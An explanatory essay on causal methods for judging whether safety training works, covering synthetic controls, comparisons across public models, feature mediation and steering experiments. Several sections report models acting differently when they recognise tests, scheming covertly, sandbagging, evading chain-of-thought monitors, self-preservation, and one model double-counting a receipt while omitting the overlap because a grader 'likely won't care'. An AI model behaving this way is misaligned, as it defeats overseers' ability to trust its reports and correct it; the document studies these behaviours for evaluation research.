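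Logs usually cover weeks or months before a training change, and the methods above make no use of the dates. Economists have long worked with repeated measurements of the same units, called panel data, often with a policy that reaches only a few of the units. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2023), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, survey this literature. One common model has interactive fixed effects:

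Yᵢₜ = τDᵢₜ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome of unit i in period t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 once the unit has received the treatment. The factor λₜ varies over time and affects all units, and μᵢ is how strongly unit i responds to it. *Correlated Synthetic Controls* (2025) gives the example of a person's unobserved ability or motivation, which may matter more at some times than at others. The more familiar difference-in-differences method uses the sum λₜ + μᵢ instead of the product, so it assumes all units would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

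Suppose a company runs three assistants and gives safety training to assistant C just before week 4. The table shows their rates of harmful compliance.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Assistant B | 4% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Assistant C | 2.4% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.2% |

Assistant C's rate rose by 2.6 points from its earlier average, while the rates of A and B rose by an average of 4.5 points. Difference-in-differences therefore gives an effect of 2.6 − 4.5 = −1.9 points. This overstates the benefit, because B reacts to a risky week much more strongly than C does. In each of the first three weeks, C's rate equalled 80% of A's plus 20% of B's. The same mixture predicts 7.2% for week 4, so the effect of the training is −1 point.

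This weighted mixture of untreated units is a synthetic control, a method made well known by a 2010 study of California's tobacco control programme. Generalised synthetic control, which Yiqing Xu proposed in 2017, estimates the factors directly. It estimates λₜ from the untreated units and μᵢ from the treated unit's history before treatment, then uses their product to predict what would have happened without the treatment. The method never fits the factors to behaviour that training could have changed, so it avoids the mistake in the coin-toss example.

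*Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) requires that the untreated units reflect all the common factors, and that the treated unit's history be enough to show how it responds to each factor. The treatment may depend on the factors but not on the remaining shocks to individual units. A company can therefore choose assistant C because it always does badly in risky weeks. But if the company chooses C because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) raised C's rate in week 3 alone, some of the later improvement would have happened anyway.

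A company with a single assistant has no untreated units. It could instead use behaviours as the rows of the table, with the behaviour that training targeted in row C and two untargeted behaviours in rows A and B. A and B then serve as control outcomes, so the method again depends on training not affecting them. If training also lowered behaviour A from 6% to 5% in week 4, the prediction for C would fall to 6.4%, and the estimated effect would shrink from −1 point to −0.2. A new grader that was stricter on some behaviours than others would also break the relation between the rows.

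Even a perfect record of the earlier weeks can't separate the effects of changes that ship on the same date. If assistant C received new standing instructions along with the safety training, the drop of 1 point is their combined effect. The instructions had no influence on weeks 1 to 3, so the factors learned from those weeks don't capture them. The company could separate the two changes by releasing them in different weeks, or by giving the new instructions to another assistant that doesn't receive the training.

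## Comparing many models to learn what safety training did

A company that ships new instructions and new safety training on the same date can't separate their effects using only its own log. Other developers combine such changes differently, so comparing many models might help. Each unit is then a model, and the causes A1 to Am are the components of its training recipe, including the safety training, the base model, the number of parameters and the share of code in the pretraining data. The outcome could be the model's rate of harmful compliance on a fixed set of requests.

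König and colleagues offer a framework for judging such comparisons. They focus on the effect of changing one part of a given recipe, which they call the recipe-specific effect. They adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences.

| Validity | Question | Problem when comparing public models |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate close to what an unlimited sample would give? | Few large models have well-documented recipes |
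| Internal | Is the association a causal effect? | Confounders and selective publication |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | Pooling families of models averages over different effects |
| Construct | Do the treatment and outcome match the research question? | None, unless stand-ins replace missing data |

They consider internal validity a key concern for observational studies of public models, because it depends on assumptions that the data can't test. Their main example of a confounder is the release date. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. This may reflect better architectures, but developers have also been tuning their training data to benchmark tasks. Safety scores could mislead in the same way. If a developer adopts a new safety-training method in the same year that it starts training on published safety tests,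 its scores will rise even if the method does nothing.

If safety training lowers harmful compliance by 10 points in one model family and not at all in another, the pooled average of 5 points is wrong for both. Estimating the two effects separately takes more models per family, and few are available.

### What factors in benchmark scores can predict

Researchers already fit factor models to the scores of public models, mostly to predict other scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. One principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family f, they related a model's components to its training compute:

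capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

The fit for the first component had an R² above 0.9. The researchers then used the components to forecast performance on harder tests, and used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks.

These claims are predictive. The terms θ_f and ν_f combine the effects of everything that distinguishes one family's recipe from another's, so the effect of any single component can't be separated out. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a base model and its fine-tuned version as two separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. That is sensible for forecasting, but any effect of safety training then appears only as an unexplained difference between two families.

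In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The first principal component of twelve capability tests explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. They correlated this component with safety scores, with higher scores always meaning safer. The table gives rank correlations for the chat models.

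| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer could present a more capable model as a safety advance by reporting its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score. The correlations support that warning, but they don't measure the effect of safety training. If safety training had raised every chat model's TruthfulQA score by 20 points, the models' ranks, and therefore the correlation, would be the same.

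A low correlation is also hard to interpret. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality, as rated by users, and its avoidance of harmful actions, and concludes that making models more capable doesn't inherently make them safer. But capability might increase harm while developers of more capable models also do more safety training, and the two effects could nearly cancel across models.

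More recent work applies factor analysis to the safety scores themselves. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They borrowed a model from educational testing, in which the probability that model m answers question j safely is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability on that benchmark, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates models. They then factor-analysed the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models with high refusal strictness refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

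The analysis describes how models differ but doesn't explain why. An analyst estimating the effect of safety training shouldn't adjust for refusal strictness, because the training is meant to change it. Differences in grading may also account for some of the factor structure. Large language models graded all four benchmarks in the first factor and none of the others, while both benchmarks in the third factor used string matching.

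Correlations across a few models are also unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how often models correctly classify stored records of safe behaviour as safe with how well the models avoid carrying out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

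Their results also show how a model's ability can affect a safety score directly. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks. AgentHarm measures how much of each task a model completes, so a model can look safe because it can't do the tasks.

### A causal model that controls for the base model

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) makes an explicitly causal claim using data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that had scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Most of these models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A strong base model raises many scores at once, so a correlation between two capabilities may only mean that some models started from a better base. Jin and colleagues therefore identified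 the base model for 3,360 models and analysed the models from each base separately.

Models built on five of the eight most common base models had nearly the same three principal components, while those built on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had different ones. A single factor analysis of the whole leaderboard would have hidden this difference.

Their causal model has three latent capabilities, z₁ to z₃, which determine the six scores in the same way for every base model. Each capability depends on the earlier ones plus a source of its own:

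z₁ = e₁

z₂ = w₂₁z₁ + e₂

z₃ = w₃₁z₁ + w₃₂z₂ + e₃

The weights w can differ between base models. Within each group, the method first splits the scores into three independent sources, which is possible only if the sources aren't normally distributed. It then tries every possible order to find one definition of the capabilities that fits this pattern in every group. The best fit came from four bases (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) with over 1,500 fine-tuned models in total. Jin and colleagues interpret z₁ as general reasoning, z₂ as instruction following and z₃ as advanced mathematics, and conclude that better instruction following improves mathematics.

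The scores alone can't establish that last claim. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't distinguish a later capability from a mixture of it and the earlier ones. Replacing z₃ with z₃ + c·z₂ fits the scores equally well and adds c to the weight w₃₂ in every group. The leaderboard can therefore show that the link is stronger for one base model than for another, but not whether it is positive, zero or negative. Jin and colleagues choose the version of each capability that best matches one benchmark. Even then, their measure of instruction following gives a weight of 0.93 to IFEval, the instruction-following test, and 0.77 to the mathematics test, so it would correlate with mathematics even if the two test scores were unrelated.

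They also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own data and measured the change in both scores.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

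Mathematics improved only for the two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues say that the link is stronger for Qwen than for Llama, and that their causal conclusions cover only the four base models in the main analysis, which exclude Gemma. They report on their project page (2025) that when they added two smaller base models, the first factor came to represent a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

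None of the six benchmarks measures safety, but the same approach to the base model applies to studies of safety training. An analyst should compare safety-trained models with other models built on the same base, and should expect the effect of safety training to vary from one base to another.

### Whether a deconfounder could work on training recipes

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) relates the recipes of 92 open pretrained models to their test scores. Using other features of the recipe alongside model size and number of training tokens improved predictions by a relative 3 to 28%. Models trained on more web data tended to be less truthful. This correlation helps predict a new model's score, but it doesn't establish that using less web data would cause a developer's own model to be more truthful, because developers who use little web data may differ in other ways.

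Recipes suit the deconfounder in one respect, because the developer and release date affect many components at once, including the architecture, the data and the safety training, and so leave correlations that a factor model can detect. But the developer and date are usually public, so an analyst can adjust for them directly. A factor model would be useful only for confounders they don't capture, such as the quality of a laboratory's private data.

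Ninety-two models are also very few for this purpose. In Adams and Hansen's simulations, accurately recovering ten hidden classes required well over a hundred causes and several hundred units.

The effective number of models is smaller still because developers adopt components in bundles. Suppose half the models are old and half are new, and 90% of the new ones but only 10% of the old ones use a certain safety-training method. An analyst who adjusts for age must compare the few exceptions in each half with the rest of that half. If a share p of a group uses the method, the information from n models is proportional to n × 4p(1 − p), so these 92 models provide about as much information as 33 that had adopted the method by coin toss. With shares of 98% and 2%, they would provide as much as seven. If every new model used the method and no old one did, overlap would fail and they would provide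 none. Yet a factor model can infer age only from components closely tied to it, and the safety training is likely to be one of them.

Some components also affect others. For example, developers usually lower the learning rate when they train a larger model, so model size and learning rate are correlated even without a confounder. The models aren't fully separate units either, since a model trained on another's answers may copy its refusals.

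Missing information may be the most serious obstacle. König and colleagues note that developers of proprietary models often keep even the number of parameters secret, and that many developers of open-weight models don't disclose their mix of pretraining data. Suppose a developer that worries about misuse does more safety training and also filters dangerous material out of its pretraining data. If only the safety training is public, the developer's worry affects just one recorded cause, so a factor model can't detect it. The analyst will credit the safety training with the effect of the filtering.

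### How much a million conversations add

It is tempting to make up for the shortage of models by logging more conversations with each one. But conversations with the same model aren't independent evidence about safety training in general, because they share everything else about that model. Let ρ be the within-model correlation, the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same model, among models that received the same treatment. Then n conversations with one model are worth

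n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table uses ρ = 0.01.

| Conversations per model | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so almost everything after the first thousand conversations is wasted for this purpose.

If the average rate of harmful compliance is 5%, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the true rates of similarly treated models have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If an analyst compares ten safety-trained models with ten others, using a million conversations with each, the margin of error for the difference is about 2 points. Treating all 20 million conversations as independent would give a margin of 0.02 points, a hundred times too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of one point, the analyst would need about 75 models in each group.

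Models also form clusters. By the same formula, 40 fine-tuned versions of one base model count as about two independent models if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Jin and colleagues' 1,500 models come from only four base models, so any claim about base models in general is based on a sample of four. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier factor analysis by Ilić and Gignac kept 591 of 3,862 leaderboard models after removing redundant ones.

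Wang and colleagues allow for such clusters by resampling whole developers instead of single models. Among 19 models, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Fine-tuning every model in the sample

Researchers can also intervene on the public models. König and colleagues describe how Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this to study whether newer models owe their efficiency partly to training on the kinds of task that appear in tests. The relevant training data were often secret, so they fine-tuned all the models in their sample on data relevant to the test task. If this narrows the gap between old and new models, differences in earlier training on such tasks probably explain part of the original gap.

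A researcher could similarly give the same safety training to every open-weight model in a sample and test each model before and after. The developer and release date can't confound this comparison, because the researcher decides which training each model gets. Stable differences between models also cancel out. If the effect has a standard deviation of one point across models, ten models give a margin of error of about 0.7 points, compared with 2 points for the earlier comparison of ten models with ten others.

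But König and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning experiment changed the question from how pretraining affects capability to how well a model adapts to the test task. The safety version of the experiment would likewise measure the effect of extra training on finished models, not the effect of the developers' own safety training.

Suppose model A complies with 20% of harmful requests and model B, whose developer reports extensive safety training, complies with 8%. After both models receive the same extra training, the rates fall to 6% and 5%. B's original safety training may have caused the initial 12-point gap, and the extra training may have given A what it had lacked. Alternatively, B may have had a less harmful base model, and the extra training may have been strong enough to hide the difference. To decide between these explanations, the researcher would need B's checkpoint from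 just before its original safety training.

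## Correlated internal features and behaviours as evidence of cause

A developer who kept the checkpoint from just before safety training can compare its internal workings with those of the finished model, as well as its answers. As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers called activations. An internal feature is a direction in the space of these numbers. If h is the list of activations at one point in the text and v is a direction of length 1, the strength of the feature there is

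f = v · h

which means multiplying the matching entries of v and h and adding up the results. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions out of many thousands. They then read the texts in which a direction is strong and give it a label, such as "harmful request". A linear probe is simpler: it is a single direction that separates two kinds of text chosen in advance, for example tests and ordinary conversations.

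Suppose a developer runs both checkpoints on the same requests. The "harmful request" feature is active in 20% of them before safety training and 60% after. Both checkpoints refuse 80% of requests when the feature is active and 10% when it isn't, so the refusal rate rises from 24% to 52%. It is tempting to say that training made the model refuse more by strengthening the feature, but that combines three claims:

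1. The feature predicts refusals.
2. The feature produces refusals, so changing its strength and nothing else would change the refusal rate.
3. Training raised the refusal rate through the feature.

The figures show only that the feature predicts refusals. If some earlier computation triggered both the feature and the refusal, the figures would be the same, but suppressing the feature would not affect refusals. Even a feature that does cause refusals may account for little of a change in how often the model refuses, if training also strengthened other triggers.

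### Measuring the part that passes through a feature

Here the feature is a possible mediator. Write F₀ and F₁ for its strength in the old and the trained checkpoint on the same request, and R₁(F₀) for whether the trained checkpoint refuses when someone sets the feature to its old strength. Then

total change = E[R₁(F₁)] − E[R₀(F₀)]

part through the feature = E[R₁(F₁)] − E[R₁(F₀)]

A researcher with the checkpoints from before and after training can record a feature's value in the old one and write it into the trained one. If this lowers the refusal rate from 52% to 30%, the feature accounts for 22 of the 28 points that training added. A doctor can't do the equivalent, which would be to give a patient a drug while holding their blood pressure at the level it would have had without the drug.

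The reverse experiment can give a different result. For example, writing the new strengths into the old checkpoint might raise its refusal rate by only 4 points, from 24% to 28%. Both results can be right if training strengthened the feature and also made later layers respond to it more, but reporting only one of them would hide this.

The calculation also assumes that the direction represents the same feature in both checkpoints. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked this for a direction that separates evaluation from ordinary use in Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from several training stages. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the direction hardly changed, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between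 any two later stages. Between the base model and the later stages, it was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. A value copied from the base model would therefore refer to a partly different feature.

### Features as the causes in a factor model

The deconfounder is unsuited to causes that affect one another, as a model's internal features can. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a feature in layer 10 can switch on another in layer 30. This makes the method a poor fit for a record of activations, with the features as causes and refusal as the outcome, even though the record's thousands of correlated columns seem to suit it.

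Overlap is also very weak, because the prompt and the model's weights fix the activations up to the point where the model starts to write. Two runs of one checkpoint on the same prompt have the same features at that point, so the log contains no case with the same prompt and a weaker feature. This is the conflict between pinpointing and overlap again. Adjusting for the full prompt accounts for every confounder that reaches the model through it, but leaves no variation in those features to compare. Sampling adds random variation once the model starts to write, but later features then depend on the sampled words, which may already include the start of a refusal.

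The stored cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated search for internal representations that conflict with the model's written reasoning or go beyond it. The search covered transcripts that Anthropic's monitors had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Such a search can find examples of a pattern, but it can't establish how common the pattern is or whether safety training changed it. Selecting transcripts this way can also create correlations among features.

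Directly changing the activations provides the comparison that the log lacks, in which the prompt stays the same and only the feature differs. Researchers have used this approach most often to study whether models behave safely because they recognise that they are being tested.

### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information from the user, fell from 13% before training to 0.4% after.

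The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The before-and-after rates fit two explanations. The model may have become less willing to act covertly anywhere, or it may have become better at noticing tests and behaving well in them, in which case it could behave much as before in ordinary use.

Schoen and colleagues therefore altered the model's reasoning to make it more or less aware of being evaluated. It acted covertly less often when it was more aware. They concluded that awareness has a causal effect on covert behaviour, and they could not rule out that it partly explained the improvement.

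This supports the claim that awareness produces good behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the training's effect came through awareness. The most sceptical reading is that training worked only by making the model aware of tests. If an aware model also never acts covertly, the unaware model's rate of covert action must be at least 13%, so at most about 3% (0.4/13) of the trained model's runs could be unaware. This reading therefore requires the trained model to have recognised at least about 97% of the tests.

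Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can't settle whether awareness of the test affected its behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) reports almost no written awareness in most of the open-weight models it examined, in scenarios designed to tempt an AI agent to misbehave, but it warns that models might act on awareness they never write down. An earlier workshop paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reports that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. A probe detects information that the model could use, but more evidence is needed to show that the model does use it.

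### Suppressing representations of being tested

Researchers can also act on the activations instead of the written reasoning. The usual method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic picked features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become much more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. When it suppressed that feature, the model wrote much less about being tested and misbehaved more.

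This experiment comes closest, of the steering experiments described here, to testing whether training changed behaviour by changing a feature, because it began with features that training had strengthened. But steering may have pushed a feature below its strength before training, in which case the rise in misbehaviour would overstate the feature's contribution.

Anthropic got a weaker result for Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

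Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave well partly because it classifies the situation as a test, in which case it would cooperate with misuse more often in real use. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, including in real use. On the second reading, steering disables a safeguard that would still be active in deployment, so the steered model looks worse than the deployed one. Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. A first step would be to measure the feature in real attempts at misuse. If it were usually active there, the second reading would become much more plausible.

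### When one intervention changes two things

A direction labelled "being tested" may also represent something else. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, investigated this in the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B and three Olmo 3 checkpoints. For each neuron (a single entry in the activations inside a layer), they compared activation in sentences that mentioned a possible test with activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They then ranked the neurons by the size of the difference.

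Fixing the top 5,000 neurons at their average values from the other sentences reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%. The share had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, fixing the top neurons also reduced refusals of harmful requests.

The intervention reduced refusals partly by weakening refusal itself, so not all of the decrease is evidence that the model refuses because it believes it is in a test. Refusals also fell in runs that contained no mention of a test, and the loss of such mentions explained only 4–10% of the decrease. Feng and colleagues found that many of the neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. When they repeated the intervention but preserved that push, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing stayed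 rare. Some of the remaining decrease may come from suppressing awareness of testing that the model doesn't write down.

Choosing cleaner sentences would probably not have avoided the problem, because the two functions share neurons in the model itself. Only 3 of the 147 sentences used to find the neurons in QwQ-32B contained explicit refusal wording.

Heidari and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, where a direction produced a behaviour while barely predicting it. They studied six open-weight models and asked a grading model to rate how clearly each answer expressed awareness of evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and this rating stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation. Yet steering along the probe's direction raised the average rating by up to 1.5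 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one.

At least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers were rated 0, which left little variation for a probe to predict. Steering also made much larger changes than ordinary prompts do. At full strength, the added vector was as large as a typical activation vector.

### Activations that the model never produces by itself

An intervention proves that, in the altered network, a particular change to the activations changes the behaviour. To draw a conclusion about the unaltered network, the researcher must assume that the altered activations work the same way as natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small constructed example in which this assumption fails.

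Their network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. They calculated the average difference between the activations of class A and class B, then added it to each class B input.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
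| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both altered inputs to class A, but this doesn't establish that the added difference is how it represents class A. The first input gets its whole total from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues call the route through unit 3 a hidden pathway. When they moved the altered activations back into the range of natural class A activations, the network no longer assigned them to class A.

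In an extended version of the network, the same alteration gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a researcher who tested only the first contexts would miss the unrelated class. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders, all produced activations outside the natural distribution. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because the difference may not affect later layers. They recommend reporting how far the altered activations depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

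Awareness experiments can have this problem because they give a model an artificial scenario while suppressing its recognition that the scenario is artificial. In ordinary use, when a model doesn't suspect a test, its prompt usually gives it no reason to. A steered model's response to this unnatural combination may reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary use.

Steering a feature in both directions partly checks whether it causes a behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-Thinking towards and away from awareness of evaluation. Self-preserving answers fell from 33.2% to 22.4% in one case and to 27.0% in the other. Awareness alone should have moved the rate in opposite directions, so some of the fall may reflect general disruption, though the model's results also varied a lot between runs. The paper also steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron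 49B, where suppressing awareness barely changed the rate and strengthening it lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. If awareness had been hiding a tendency towards self-preservation, suppressing awareness should have raised the rate, but it did not do so in either model.

Another check is to intervene on random neurons. Feng and colleagues tested whether fixing the neurons they had chosen weakened a probe's signal that the model was being tested, measured before the model had written anything. The signal fell by 1.98 units when they fixed 30,000 neurons, but it also fell by 1.07 when they fixed random ones. More than half of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the choice of neurons.

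Rewording the prompt keeps the activations closer to natural ones, but small changes in wording matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a special marker when it recognises a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, probably because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Prompts also changed the marker's frequency more than steering did.

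### When training changes what a monitor can see

Developers often measure misbehaviour by having another model read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before and during its work. Training can change that reasoning as well as the behaviour. Leaving out false alarms,

share of runs flagged = share with misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour detected

If an old model misbehaves in 2% of runs and the monitor detects 80% of these cases, it flags 1.6% of runs. If a new model misbehaves just as often but writes less about what it is doing, detection might fall to 40%. The monitor would then flag 0.8% of runs, and misbehaviour would appear to have halved even though its rate was unchanged.

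OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes this problem a practical one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

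In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better behaviour could explain the whole drop, and so could a halving of the monitor's detection rate, as in the example above. Each could also explain part of it. The overview doesn't give the monitor's detection rate for either model or the number of flags that depended on the written reasoning.

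Some evidence favours OpenAI's view that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI's researchers also found fewer destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, where a grader can often judge the behaviour from the actions alone. They add that the worrying findings about evasion come largely from tests in which they told the model to evade. But whether the reasoning contains incriminating content also matters when nobody asks for evasion. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability, which concerns how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. The paper also describes separate tests with and without pressure to evade.

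A developer could check the count by having the monitor judge both models from their actions alone. It could also collect known cases of misbehaviour from each model and measure what share the monitor detects. In the numerical example, dividing each model's measured rate by this share (1.6% by 0.8 and 0.8% by 0.4) gives the correct rate of 2% for both. This correction assumes that the monitor detects known and unknown cases at the same rate, which is doubtful if the known cases come from a model instructed to misbehave.

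Counts of test awareness have the same weakness. For each stage of Olmo 3's training, the table gives the share of answers that Heidari and colleagues' grader rated above 0.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, written awareness rose by more than half in the last stage, although the internal direction barely changed and the probe had stopped improving after supervised fine-tuning. The model may have started to write more about a distinction it already represented. Feng and colleagues saw a similar late rise in larger Olmo checkpoints but also found more neurons associated with mentioning tests at that stage, so there may have been some internal change as well.

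Anthropic described written awareness as "significantly higher than in prior models" for Claude Sonnet 5, then found less of it in Claude Opus 5 but didn't know why. It searched Opus 5's activations with a tool that translates them into short descriptions. In one expense-auditing task, the model identified a receipt that it might count twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

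The example suggests that a model can represent a grader without writing about one. It doesn't prove that this representation caused the omission, because nobody suppressed it and ran the task again. The descriptions also come from a trained translator, which may misinterpret the activations.

### More than one explanation for the same network

Even many successful interventions may not rule out all but one explanation. Suppose a network refuses whenever either of two features is active, and harmful requests always activate both. Suppressing either feature alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. These results would be the same in a network where refusals depend on a third feature instead. Suppressing both features together eliminates the refusals in the first network.

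Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether interpretability methods lead to a unique explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could support several interpretations. Large language models have far more candidate explanations, but that alone doesn't show that they often have several equally good ones.

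*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the field's failures to this lack of identification. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs. The paper recommends asking questions that distinguish between the candidate explanations, and restricting the candidates enough that only a few can fit.

Sparse autoencoders apply such a restriction because they are trained to explain activations with few active features. Without it, the directions could be rotated and recombined without changing the activations they reconstruct, much as the latent capabilities behind benchmark scores could be redefined. The restriction helps only if the model actually uses few features at a time. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests the easier question of whether autoencoders,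 probes and other methods find equivalent features. Agreement would be reassuring, but methods that learn from the same prompts can make the same mistake.

For safety training, the prompts are the main difficulty. One explanation of a trained model's refusals is that it refuses harmful requests, and another is that it does so only when it recognises a test.

| Request | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses them only in tests |
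|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a test | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, in ordinary use | Complies | Complies |
| Harmful, in ordinary use | Refuses | Complies |

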